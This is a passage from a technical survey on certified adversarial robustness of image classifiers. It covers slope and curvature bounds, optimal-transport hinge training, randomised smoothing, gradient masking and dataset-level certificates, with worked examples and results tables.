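Slope bounds multiply across layers, so a chain of layers that each have slope bound 1 also has slope bound 1. The slope bound of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. For an exact certificate, the layers should also avoid shrinking the gradient. Orthogonal matrices preserve the gradient's length, but a ReLU removes part of the gradient where its input is negative. Many designs therefore use GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values and so only rearranges them.

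Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control the weight matrices. Designers can penalise departures from orthogonality during training, compute each matrix with a formula that always gives a permitted one, or have the optimiser move only among orthogonal matrices. The penalty brings the matrices close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Attention layers make transformers harder to bound, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

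These restrictions don't necessarily prevent a network from approximating a signed distance. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with residual connections and slope bound 1 can approximate any scalar function with that slope bound on a closed, bounded region. They don't know of an equivalent result for networks with several outputs.

Whether a trained network's slope reaches the limit depends partly on the loss. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, study the function that minimises a strictly convex loss under a slope limit. They prove that this function is unique for data with a density on a bounded convex region. A Lagrange multiplier at each input measures how strongly the limit binds there. Where the multiplier is positive, the gradient has the full permitted length. Elsewhere the function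 may be flatter, and any flatter stretch on the way to the decision boundary makes the certified distance smaller than the true distance.

### A training loss from optimal transport

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, chose a loss that rewards steepness between the classes. Let P₊ and P₋ be the distributions of the two classes, and let the cost of transport be distance, not squared distance. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality states that the least average distance needed to turn P₊ into P₋ equals

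max over f with slope bound 1 of {E_{P₊}[f(X)] − E_{P₋}[f(Z)]}.

For the best f and the best transport plan, the average of f(x) − f(z) over matched pairs therefore equals the average of ‖x − z‖. The slope bound keeps f(x) − f(z) from exceeding ‖x − z‖ for any pair, so the two are equal for almost every pair. So the score falls at the maximum rate the bound allows along the straight path from x to its partner z.

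If f(x) is positive and f(z) is negative, the transport path crosses the boundary at distance f(x) from x. The certificate rules out any nearer adversarial example, so a nearest one lies on this path.

But maximising this difference can produce a poor classifier. Suppose that the positive class has 60% of its mass at 0 and 40% at 6, and that the negative class has 40% at 5 and 60% at 11. The best transport plan moves mass rightward across every point between 0 and 11, so the best f decreases over that whole interval. It therefore gives the positive input at 6 a lower score than the negative input at 5, and no threshold on f labels all four positions correctly.

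Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a hinge term and minimise

E_{P₋}[f(Z)] − E_{P₊}[f(X)] + αE[max(0, 1 − yf(X))],

where y is 1 or −1 according to the class. The last expectation runs over both classes, and the term penalises every input that isn't on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. In the example with equally common classes, any α above 1 makes the best functions rise between 5 and 6. One of them equals −0.5 at 5 and 0.5 at 6 and labels everything correctly. Its certificates are exact, with a radius of 4.5 for the two outer inputs and 0.5 for the two inner ones.

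They prove that the new loss still corresponds to a transport problem, whose plan can give some inputs extra weight. The full-rate argument applies to the pairs in that plan. They also prove that an optimal f exists and that, if the plan has a density, some optimal f has a gradient of length 1 almost surely. If the classes are equally common and more than 2ε apart, the best function with slope bound 1/ε separates them with zero hinge loss.

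These theorems concern the exact optimum, so the evidence that attacks on trained networks follow the transport path is experimental. The team trained networks to detect eyeglasses in CelebA, a set of face photographs, and attacked them in three ways. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent for Euclidean perturbations of length 2 and 5.

| Training | No attack | One step (2 / 5) | Repeated steps (2 / 5) | Carlini–Wagner (2 / 5) |
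|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.04 | 90.52 / 82.96 | 81.98 / 61.35 | 32.14 / 13.17 |
| Slope one, hinge only | 97.20 | 86.79 / 37.70 | 88.65 / 34.90 | 80.80 / 29.46 |
| Slope one, transport and hinge | 96.07 | 87.44 / 64.01 | 88.75 / 69.79 | 88.62 / 56.44 |

Serrurier and colleagues infer from the similar results in the last row that the best attacks follow the gradient. At length 2 the three accuracies differ by only 1.3 points, compared with almost 8 for the hinge loss alone. But at length 5 they differ by 13 points, so a single straight step no longer does as well as a search. The repeated-step attack is also weaker than the one-step attack at both lengths, so it missed attacks that existed. Because the attacks are imperfect, their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is optimal.

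The images are consistent with the theory. Attacks on the transport-trained network visibly added or erased glasses, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were barely detectable. However, Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the constant they use to normalise convolutional layers isn't a strict upper bound on slope, so the certified radii for these networks are not proven.

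Later networks were designed more directly around the signed distance. Brau and colleagues describe networks built so that the gradient has length 1, for which the certificate is meant to equal the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described in the first section, gives a bound on slope without constraining the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. Let G_c(x) be the probability that the original classifier, or base classifier, labels a noisy copy of x as c. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the largest G_c(x). G_c changes gradually even where the base classifier's label jumps, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have similar distributions.

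How fast can the leading class A lose probability when the attacker moves x by a vector v of length r? The move makes a noisy copy w more or less likely by the factor

exp(v·(w − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)),

which increases in the direction of v. Suppose class A has probability p_A at x. It loses the most if its region consists of the copies with the lowest factors, which are all those on the near side of a hyperplane perpendicular to v. A half-space is therefore the worst case.

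If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, this hyperplane lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, and after the move class A keeps the probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

So Φ⁻¹(G_A) falls by at most r/σ for any base classifier, which gives it slope bound 1/σ. By the same argument, the runner-up's Φ⁻¹(G_B) rises by at most r/σ. The label can't change before the two meet, at

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

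*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) credits this radius to Cohen and colleagues and proves it again using a bound on slope.

The function Φ⁻¹ rescales the score, as the inverse of tanh did above. Without rescaling, G_A has a slope of at most 0.399/σ, which gives a certified radius of 1.23σ for two classes and p_A = 0.99. Rescaling increases the radius to 2.33σ.

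If the base classifier is linear, its regions are half-spaces and the radius is exact. Otherwise the radius may be much smaller than the true distance. Suppose the base classifier assigns class A to inputs between −1 and 1 on a line, and σ = 1. At zero, p_A is 0.683, so R = 0.475, but the smoothed label changes only at about 0.93. Smoothing has also moved the boundary there from 1. For the disc of radius 1 in the plane, the same noise removes the inner class entirely, since even at the centre only 39% of noisy copies fall inside the disc.

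For a neural network, p_A and p_B have no usable formula, so the certifier estimates them from noisy copies and allows for sampling error. That allowance limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. With 2,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, the certifier can then conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9965, which caps the radius at 2.7σ for two classes. Using 200,000 copies raises the cap only to 4.0σ.

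### Attacking a smoothed classifier

The attacker has to fool the average over noise, not the base classifier on a few noisy copies. Let F_y be the probability that the base network assigns to the true class. Salman and colleagues solve

maximise −log E[F_y(z + noise)] over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε.

Moving the logarithm inside the average gives a different and worse attack. Suppose there are two classes and two noisy copies, and one attack gives the true class a probability of 0.4 on both copies, while another gives it 0.999 on one and 0.01 on the other. The first attack changes the label because the average probability is 0.4, but the second fails because the average is just over 0.5. The average of −log F_y is 0.92 for the first and 2.30 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the attack that fails. Salman and colleagues report that earlier attacks of this kind were ineffective.

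Their attack applies projected gradient descent to an estimate of this objective. The estimate averages F_y over copies of the image with different noise vectors added, and the attack reuses the same vectors at every step. They used 1 to 8 noise vectors per image in training and up to 128 in testing, and more than 128 helped little. An alternative method needs no gradients of the network and can attack the majority vote directly, but it was weak in practice, perhaps because its estimates vary too much.

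Smoothing also helps with the uniqueness question from earlier sections. If the loss is the probability of error, 1 − G_y, averaging over the noise limits its curvature to L = 0.484/σ² for any base classifier, even a ReLU network with no curvature bound. The penalised attack is therefore unique whenever λ > 0.242/σ², or about 0.97 at σ = 0.5. However, this condition again limits the attack to a short length, at most K/L = 0.82σ.

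### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. *LiST* (2026) states that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists slope-bounded networks and randomised smoothing as the best current methods for Euclidean perturbations.

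*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results among slope-bounded networks. Its network uses orthogonal matrices and replaces convolutions with operations that only shift parts of the image representation. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the largest model on each dataset. The radii are Euclidean, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of one brightness level produces a perturbation of size 36/255.

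| Dataset | No attack | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for radius 1, had 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius and 41.0% accuracy without an attack. The best comparable network from 2025, BRONet, reached 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the three CIFAR-10 radii with generated images, so the gains there were between 1 and 3.4 points. On ImageNet, BRONet reached 40.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 with 86 million parameters and generated images, while LipNeXt reached 41.2% with two billion parameters but no generated images.

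Smoothed classifiers can certify more images than slope-bounded networks at the same radius, but they need much more computation per prediction. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56.08% on ImageNet at radius 0.14 with σ = 0.5. This was a baseline for testing a method that needs less computation, not an attempt at a record. It took 2,000 passes through the network per image, whereas a slope-bounded network needs one. The smoothed classifier certified a label for 70.06% of the images, so the certified label was wrong for about 14% of all images.

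Smoothing already had an advantage at larger radii in 2019, when Salman and colleagues used extra data to certify 63% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5. More recent systems remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, and then classify the result. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this approach as state of the art.

The higher figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) need more caution. The paper reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its table. These radii limit the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which is never smaller than the Euclidean distance, so each allows fewer perturbations than the same Euclidean radius. The method also replaces most of the sampling with calculations on a locally linear approximation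 of the network. A certificate needs a proven lower bound on p_A, and a linear approximation doesn't provide one unless its error is also bounded.

Certificates from slope bounds can also fail in practice. Brau and colleagues note that the usual method for computing a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates K and exaggerates the radius. They also describe a test that exploited errors in one certifier's code. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than that percentage allows.

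A certifier proved correct for exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because deployed networks round their calculations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program, even though the program did its own calculations exactly. Someone who controls a network's weights could make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. To fix this, Murray keeps the slope bound for the network in exact arithmetic and adds a bound on how much rounding can change the scores anywhere in the certified ball.

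## What does a limit on curvature add to a robustness certificate?

A slope certificate is calculated as if the margin falls at its steepest possible rate from the input onward. With a curvature bound, the certifier can start from the slope measured at the input, and the bound limits how quickly that slope can steepen, so the certified radius is often larger. A curvature bound can also be used to prove that an attack exists and, for some inputs, to identify the nearest adversarial example exactly.

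### The safe radius

Suppose the classifier labels x correctly with margin m, the gradient of the margin at x has length g, and the margin has curvature bound L. (In this section, L usually refers to the margin instead of the loss.) At a distance s from x, the slope is at most g + Ls. Over a distance r, the margin can therefore fall by at most gr + Lr²/2. The label can't change while this is below m, which gives the safe radius

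r = (−g + √(g² + 2Lm))/L.

With m = 1, g = 1 and L = 0.5, the radius is about 0.83. Knowing only that the slope never exceeds 2 gives a radius of 0.5.

With several classes, the certifier applies the formula to each difference F_y − F_j and takes the smallest radius. The curvature limit only has to hold for these differences, so two scores can each curve sharply as long as they curve in the same way. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) also makes this point.

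A curvature bound L gives a better certificate than a slope bound K only if L is small enough. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* gives a condition for this, which simplifies to L ≤ 2K(K − g)/m. In the example, the curvature certificate is better for any L below 4. Using both bounds can certify a larger radius than either alone, because the slope at distance s is at most the smaller of K and g + Ls. At L = 4, each bound alone certifies a radius of 0.5, and the two together certify 0.56.

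The bounds can also be specific to the input. A slope or curvature bound usually compares every pair of points, but a certificate for x only needs pairs that include x. *Compositional Curvature Bounds* calls a bound over only those pairs an anchored constant. The score tanh(x) from the previous section shows how much this helps. At x = 2, the boundary is 2 away.

| Bound on tanh | Value | Certified radius at x = 2 |
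|---|---|---|
| Slope, all pairs | 1 | 0.96 |
| Curvature, all pairs | 0.77 | 1.49 |
| Slope, anchored at 2 | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| Curvature, anchored at 2 | 0.50 | 1.83 |

The gradient term g is essential. In the example above, leaving it out would give a "safe" radius of 2 instead of 0.83. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examines a certificate that omits the term on the grounds that training has reached a minimum. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of individual examples can still be large, because only their average has to be zero. In Opazo's example, the certificate underestimates an increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

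### When the certificate finds the attack

The formula uses only the length of the gradient at x. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, use the whole function and obtain a test for whether the certificate is exact. Let f be the true class's score minus the score of one rival class. The certificate problem is to minimise ½‖z − x‖² over all z with f(z) = 0. Its dual replaces the constraint with a multiplier η:

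d(η) = min over z of {½‖z − x‖² + ηf(z)}.

At the nearest boundary point, f is zero, so the expression in braces equals half the squared distance to the boundary. The minimum over all z can't exceed this value, so every η gives a lower bound on the distance. The certifier searches for the η that gives the largest bound.

Computing d(η) is easy only if the expression is convex in z. Suppose the curvatures of f lie between −A and B, for positive A and B. The squared distance adds a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the expression is convex for all η between −1/B and 1/A. For a correctly classified input, the useful multipliers are positive. Dividing the expression by η then gives a penalised attack on f with λ = 1/(2η), and η < 1/A becomes λ > A/2, which is the familiar condition λ > L/2 with A in place of L.

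Let z* be the minimiser at the best permitted η. If f(z*) = 0, then z* is on the boundary and its distance from x equals the lower bound. No boundary point can be closer, so z* is the nearest one. It therefore gives both the certificate and the attack, since no attack towards this class can work if it is smaller than the distance from x to z*, and moving x to z* reaches the boundary.

For tanh at x = 1, the multiplier η = 1 gives z* = 0, which is on the boundary. This multiplier is below the limit 1/A, which is about 1.30, so the test succeeds. At x = 2, reaching the boundary would require η = 2, which is above the limit, so the test fails. The largest permitted multiplier still gives a proven lower bound of 1.58 on the distance to the boundary. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to z*, which is only 0.11 in this case. That certificate remains valid when the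 test fails, but it can be far smaller than the true distance.

The attack problem fixes a budget ρ and minimises f(z) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ρ. Its dual is

max over η of min over z of {f(z) + (η/2)(‖z − x‖² − ρ²)},

and the inner problem is convex for η ≥ A. If the solution is at distance exactly ρ, it is the best possible attack on f within the budget.

How often the tests succeed depends mainly on how the network is trained. Singla and Feizi trained fully connected sigmoid networks on MNIST, with and without a penalty on a proven curvature bound. The table gives percentages, with ρ = 0.5 for the attack problem.

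| Layers | Curvature penalty | Accuracy | Best attack proven | Nearest example proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 98.77 | 5.05 | 2.24 |
| 2 | Yes | 98.30 | 100 | 44.17 |
| 3 | No | 98.52 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 | Yes | 97.60 | 100 | 22.59 |
| 4 | No | 98.22 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Yes | 95.24 | 100 | 19.53 |

Singla and Feizi's method finds the best attack only for inputs that pass the test, so the general problem discussed earlier remains hard.

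They also trained softplus networks on attacks from the dual problem, together with the curvature penalty. At a Euclidean radius of 1.58, which is enough to change every pixel of an MNIST image by about 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two-layer network had a certified accuracy of 69.79%. The best method based on interval bounds, which pass a range of possible values for each neuron through the network, had 44.96%. The advantage shrank with depth, with accuracies of 57.78% against 44.74% for three layers and 53.19% against 44.66% for four.

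These results are from 2020 and concern small networks, with 1,024 neurons per layer and differentiable activations. By default, Singla and Feizi considered only the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. Another class's boundary may be closer, so a "provably nearest" example is nearest only for the runner-up, and a complete certificate would have to check every other class.

### Bounding the curvature of a network

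All of this requires a proven value of L. For a two-layer network, the second derivatives of f depend on the input only through the second derivatives of the activations. Singla and Feizi replace each activation's second derivative with its largest or smallest possible value and obtain A and B from the eigenvalues of two fixed matrices. For deeper networks, their bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, much like the simplest slope bound, and becomes loose as layers are added.

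Limiting curvature has a large effect on certificates. Singla and Feizi calculated average certified radii on 150 correctly classified MNIST images and compared them with those from CROWN, an earlier certifier that uses slopes.

| Layers | CROWN, no penalty | Curvature, no penalty | CROWN, with penalty | Curvature, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.485 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.246 | 0.069 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
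| 4 | 0.195 | 0.005 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

Without the penalty, the curvature certificate is better only for two layers. With a small penalty, it is better at every depth.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds* computes L one layer at a time. Suppose an inner function has slope bound K₁ and curvature bound L₁, and an outer function has K₂ and L₂. The composition then has curvature bound

K₂L₁ + L₂K₁².

The first term covers changes in the inner function's gradient, which the outer function magnifies by up to K₂. The second covers changes in the outer function's gradient. One of its K₁ factors appears because the inner function magnifies the distance between two inputs, and the other because the chain rule multiplies by the inner function's gradient.

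Ten layers, each with slope bound 2 and curvature bound 1, have a combined curvature bound of 523,776. If each layer has slope bound 1 instead, the curvature bounds add up to 10, which is a good reason to combine curvature control with the slope-one layers of the previous section. The method also covers convolutions and residual connections. It needs only a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, so it can handle exponential linear units, whose second derivative is undefined at zero.

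On CIFAR-10, a six-layer fully connected network trained with this bound as a penalty had a certified accuracy of 52.09% at radius 36/255 and 29.17% at 108/255. A network of the same size trained with a method that controls slope reached 42.73% and 12.6% at the same radii. Adding the penalty to a slope-one network raised its certified accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% at the smaller radius and from 26.5% to 31.6% at the larger one, but lowered its accuracy without an attack from 57.2% to 53.2%. Slope-bounded networks such as LipNeXt, described in the previous section, have since reached much higher certified accuracy.

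A certifier can go one step further and bound how fast the curvature itself changes. If κ is the sharpest downward curvature at x (or zero if there is none) and Q is that bound, the margin falls by at most

gr + κr²/2 + Qr³/6.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, show how to compute Q layer by layer. The new bound is at least as good as the one using L whenever r ≤ 3(L − κ)/Q, so it helps most over short distances. They tested it on a small network that steers a quadrotor drone, with a procedure that splits the input region into pieces until the bounds are tight enough. At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of pieces fell from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At 0.001, the number of pieces fell by almost three quarters, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds. The experiment doesn't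 show whether the extra bound is worth computing for image classifiers.

### Proving that an attack exists

A slope bound limits how fast the margin can fall but never guarantees that it falls at all. A curvature bound does both. If the attacker moves straight against the gradient, the slope can't flatten out faster than at rate L, so over a distance r the margin falls by at least gr − Lr²/2. This is enough to reach the boundary if g² ≥ 2Lm, and it happens within a distance of

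(g − √(g² − 2Lm))/L.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds* calls this an attack certificate. Together with the safe radius, it confines the nearest adversarial example to a range of distances. For m = g = 1, the range narrows quickly as L falls:

| L | Safe radius | Attack proven within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

For any L above 0.5, the formula proves no attack, although one may exist.

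On one CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, the method produced attack certificates for 808 of the 10,000 test images, 645 of them within a radius of 36/255. Therefore, at most 49.74% of the images can be robust at that radius, and the safe-radius certificates proved that at least 47.16% are.

But projected gradient descent left only 48.46% correctly classified, which is a tighter upper limit. An attack that changes the label needs no certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on the changed image. So in this test the certificates made a search unnecessary for the images they covered, but they didn't narrow the range that an ordinary attack had already given.

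### Does penalising curvature make networks robust?

Adversarial training flattens the loss around the data, as the first section mentioned. This could be what makes the network robust or merely a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for low curvature directly, without showing the network any attacks. Their penalty is

‖∇ℓ(x + hv) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where v is a unit vector in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack and h is a short distance. It measures how much the gradient changes on the way to x + hv. They chose this direction because the loss tends to bend most sharply along its gradient. The finite step matters for ReLU networks, whose scores have zero curvature except where their linear pieces meet.

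After 20 epochs of this training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, and a larger Wide ResNet reached 41.4%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively. The attack used 20 steps of projected gradient descent and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. The penalty needs only two gradient computations per update, while a strong attack needs around ten.

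This is reasonable evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived the safe-radius formula for a quadratic approximation of the loss, in which higher curvature reduces the radius if everything else stays the same. But slope and curvature tend to fall together in training, which makes it hard to credit either alone. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that penalising the length of the gradient and adversarial training each lowered normalised curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, with the gradient penalty lowering it slightly more.

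Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, describe adversarial training as minimising, to first order, the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of the loss gradient. The first term positions the decision boundary, and the second smooths the classifier. Smoothing alone may not protect a classifier. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. Helland and VanHoudnos class it as a smoothness penalty, but it is well known to fail against strong attacks.

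Less curvature isn't always better either. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the curvature of the activation function and found the best robustness when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. This doesn't contradict the safe-radius formula, because the network's curvature with respect to its input depends on more than the activation's curvature. The paper explains the decline above 10 in terms of curvature with respect to the weights.

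Training could also lower a penalty without changing the classifier's predictions. Opazo points out that adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all scores equally, which leaves every prediction unchanged but can make one popular measure of flatness arbitrarily large. Centring the weights first removes this problem.

The certified results for curvature penalties don't depend on how strong an attack is. But the penalty both changes the network and tightens the bound used to certify it, so a rise in certified accuracy overstates the gain in robustness if the bound was loose without the penalty.

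### When a flat loss hides an attack

An attack that follows the gradient of the loss can miss a nearby adversarial example because of gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines gradient masking as a local gradient that doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

In the running example, suppose we multiply the margin by 100, so that the loss is log(1 + e^(−100x)). The labels don't change, and the boundary stays at zero. At x = 2, however, the gradient's magnitude is about 10⁻⁸⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Gradient ascent therefore doesn't move the input, and a curvature penalty computed there is also zero. But an attacker who can move the input by slightly more than 2 can change the label.

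*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and an attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant made the gradients usable. An attack using the DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, reduced accuracy to 41.16%.

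An overly rough loss surface can also mask gradients. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence had a spiky loss surface with many local optima. Averaging the loss over the defence's random choices smoothed it enough to reveal its overall shape. Even adversarial training can produce such surfaces. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found jagged losses and overestimated robustness in some runs of TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between predictions on clean and perturbed images.

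The problem has been common among published defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one major conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Later tests with AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight.

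AutoAttack exposes gradient masking by combining four attacks that fail in different ways. Two follow the gradients of different losses, one looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one searches at random without gradients. Against one defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%, the boundary attack found no adversarial examples, the gradient attack on the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and random search reduced it to 20.44%. Random search should not beat a gradient attack if the gradients are informative, so this result is a warning sign of masking.

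The curvature-penalised networks held up much better. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already tried 100 attack steps, which lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack, which left accuracy at 44.5%. AutoAttack lowered the two networks' accuracies by 2.6 and 2.9 points, to 33.70% and 38.50%. A standard adversarially trained network lost 3.0 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The penalty's benefit is therefore not just masking, though it is smaller than that of adversarial training.

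A loss with low curvature can make attacks easier to find. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, changing each pixel by at most 4/255. One gradient step reduced accuracy to 38.0%, and 20 steps reduced it to 0.2%. After adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the 20-step attack, so a single step was nearly as effective as 20.

Passing such tests doesn't prove that a network is robust. Researchers often use a checklist of five warning signs for masked gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it isn't conclusive because it misses some cases. A curvature certificate avoids this problem because its L has to hold along the whole path, including the part that the gradient at x doesn't reveal. For the scaled loss above, L is 2,500,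 and the certificate at x = 2 shrinks to about 0.02, far below the true distance of 2. But the flatness at x can't inflate it.

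## What can penalised attacks certify about a whole dataset?

Attacking every input in a dataset with the same penalty gives an upper limit on the average loss that any attacker can cause with a given total budget, however the attacker divides it among the inputs. The limit is exact at one particular budget. Computing the limit requires the true optimum of the penalised problem at each input, and a bound on curvature makes it possible to find that optimum.

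### The dataset certificate

The certificate of Sinha and colleagues is the upper limit from the duality between budget and penalty. For every distribution Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ and every λ ≥ 0,

E_Q[ℓ(Z)] ≤ λρ + E_P[φ(X)].

It follows from the definition of φ, which gives ℓ(z) ≤ φ(x) + λ‖z − x‖², by averaging both sides over the optimal transport plan from P to Q.

The certificate is exact at the budget that the attack map T uses, ρ̂ = E‖T(X) − X‖². Since φ(x) = ℓ(T(x)) − λ‖T(x) − x‖², the certificate at ρ = ρ̂ equals E[ℓ(T(X))]. T reaches this average loss within the budget ρ̂, so no smaller upper bound would be valid.

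In the running example, the two inputs, 1 and −1, are equally weighted, both have label +1, and λ = 0.5. The optimal attack moves them left by 0.341 and 0.866. The mean squared distance is 0.433, and the mean loss rises from 0.813 to 1.213, so 1.213 is the certified worst-case mean loss at ρ = 0.433. The mean of φ is 0.997, so for any other budget ρ the certified upper bound on the mean loss is 0.997 + 0.5ρ.

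| Budget ρ | Certificate at λ = 0.5 | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 0.813 |
| 0.1 | 1.047 | 0.997 |
| 0.433 | 1.213 | 1.213 |
| 1 | 1.497 | 1.446 |

The true worst case is a concave function of ρ, and the certificate is a straight line with slope λ that touches its curve at ρ̂. Certifying a different budget exactly requires finding the λ whose attack uses that budget. For ρ = 1, λ is about 0.35.

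The certificate also covers a weaker attacker who can move each input by at most √ρ. If each input in the example can move by at most 0.658, the worst mean loss is 1.185.

### Why the attack has to be optimal

A search for the best attack can underestimate φ but never overestimate it. If the search stops short of the optimum, the computed certificate is too low by the average shortfall, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call the adversarial error. The certificate may then no longer be a true upper limit.

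For example, at λ = 0.05 gradient ascent from the input 4.5 stops at a value of 0.012, although φ is 0.504. If the dataset contains only this input, the figure computed for ρ = 10 is 0.012 + 0.5 = 0.512. But an attacker can move about 12% of the mass to −4.5 within this budget and raise the average loss to 0.567.

When 2λ > L, ascent from any starting point leads to the optimum, and the certifier can also allow for stopping early. Write h(z) = ℓ(z) − λ‖z − x‖² as before. If ascent stops at u, strong concavity limits the shortfall at that input to

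‖∇h(u)‖²/(2(2λ − L)).

Adding this amount to h(u) gives a proven upper limit on φ(x). It works even if the certifier takes no steps at all. Then u = x, the penalty is zero, and ∇h(u) is the gradient of the loss at the clean input. Averaging over the data and choosing the best λ gives

E_Q[ℓ(Z)] ≤ E_P[ℓ(X)] + G√ρ + Lρ/2,

where G is the root-mean-square length of the gradient over the clean data. In the two-input example this is 1.230, only 0.017 above the exact worst case, and it requires no attack. It does require a proven L, and for a deep network the last term can be enormous.

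The multi-start and convex-network attacks of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use values of λ far below L/2, where there is no such allowance. They may come closer to the true φ than plain ascent does, but the values they find are lower bounds on φ, so they can't serve as certificates.

### From average loss to error rate

Most users care about errors. With two classes, an input on the wrong side of the boundary or exactly on it has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the error rate is at most the average loss divided by log 2. For the two-input example, this bound is 1.213/0.693 = 1.75, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Even before any attack, the bound is 0.813/0.693 = 1.17, while the actual clean error rate is 0.5.

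The true worst-case error rate at ρ = 0.433 is 0.933. Half the mass is at the input −1, which is misclassified even without an attack. Moving the other half from 1 to the boundary would take a budget of 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.433 can move 87% of it.

The conversion gives a better bound on data that the classifier labels confidently, but the bound is still loose. If the dataset contains only the input 4, the certificate at λ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.433 limits the error rate to 34%. Reducing λ to 1/8, the smallest value that the curvature condition allows in this example, lowers the limit to 11%. The true worst case is 2.7%, because flipping the whole mass would take a budget of 16 and a budget of 0.433 can flip only that fraction. The bound is at least λρ/log 2 for any dataset, so a classifier that needs a large λ has a poor guarantee on errors even if it is very accurate.

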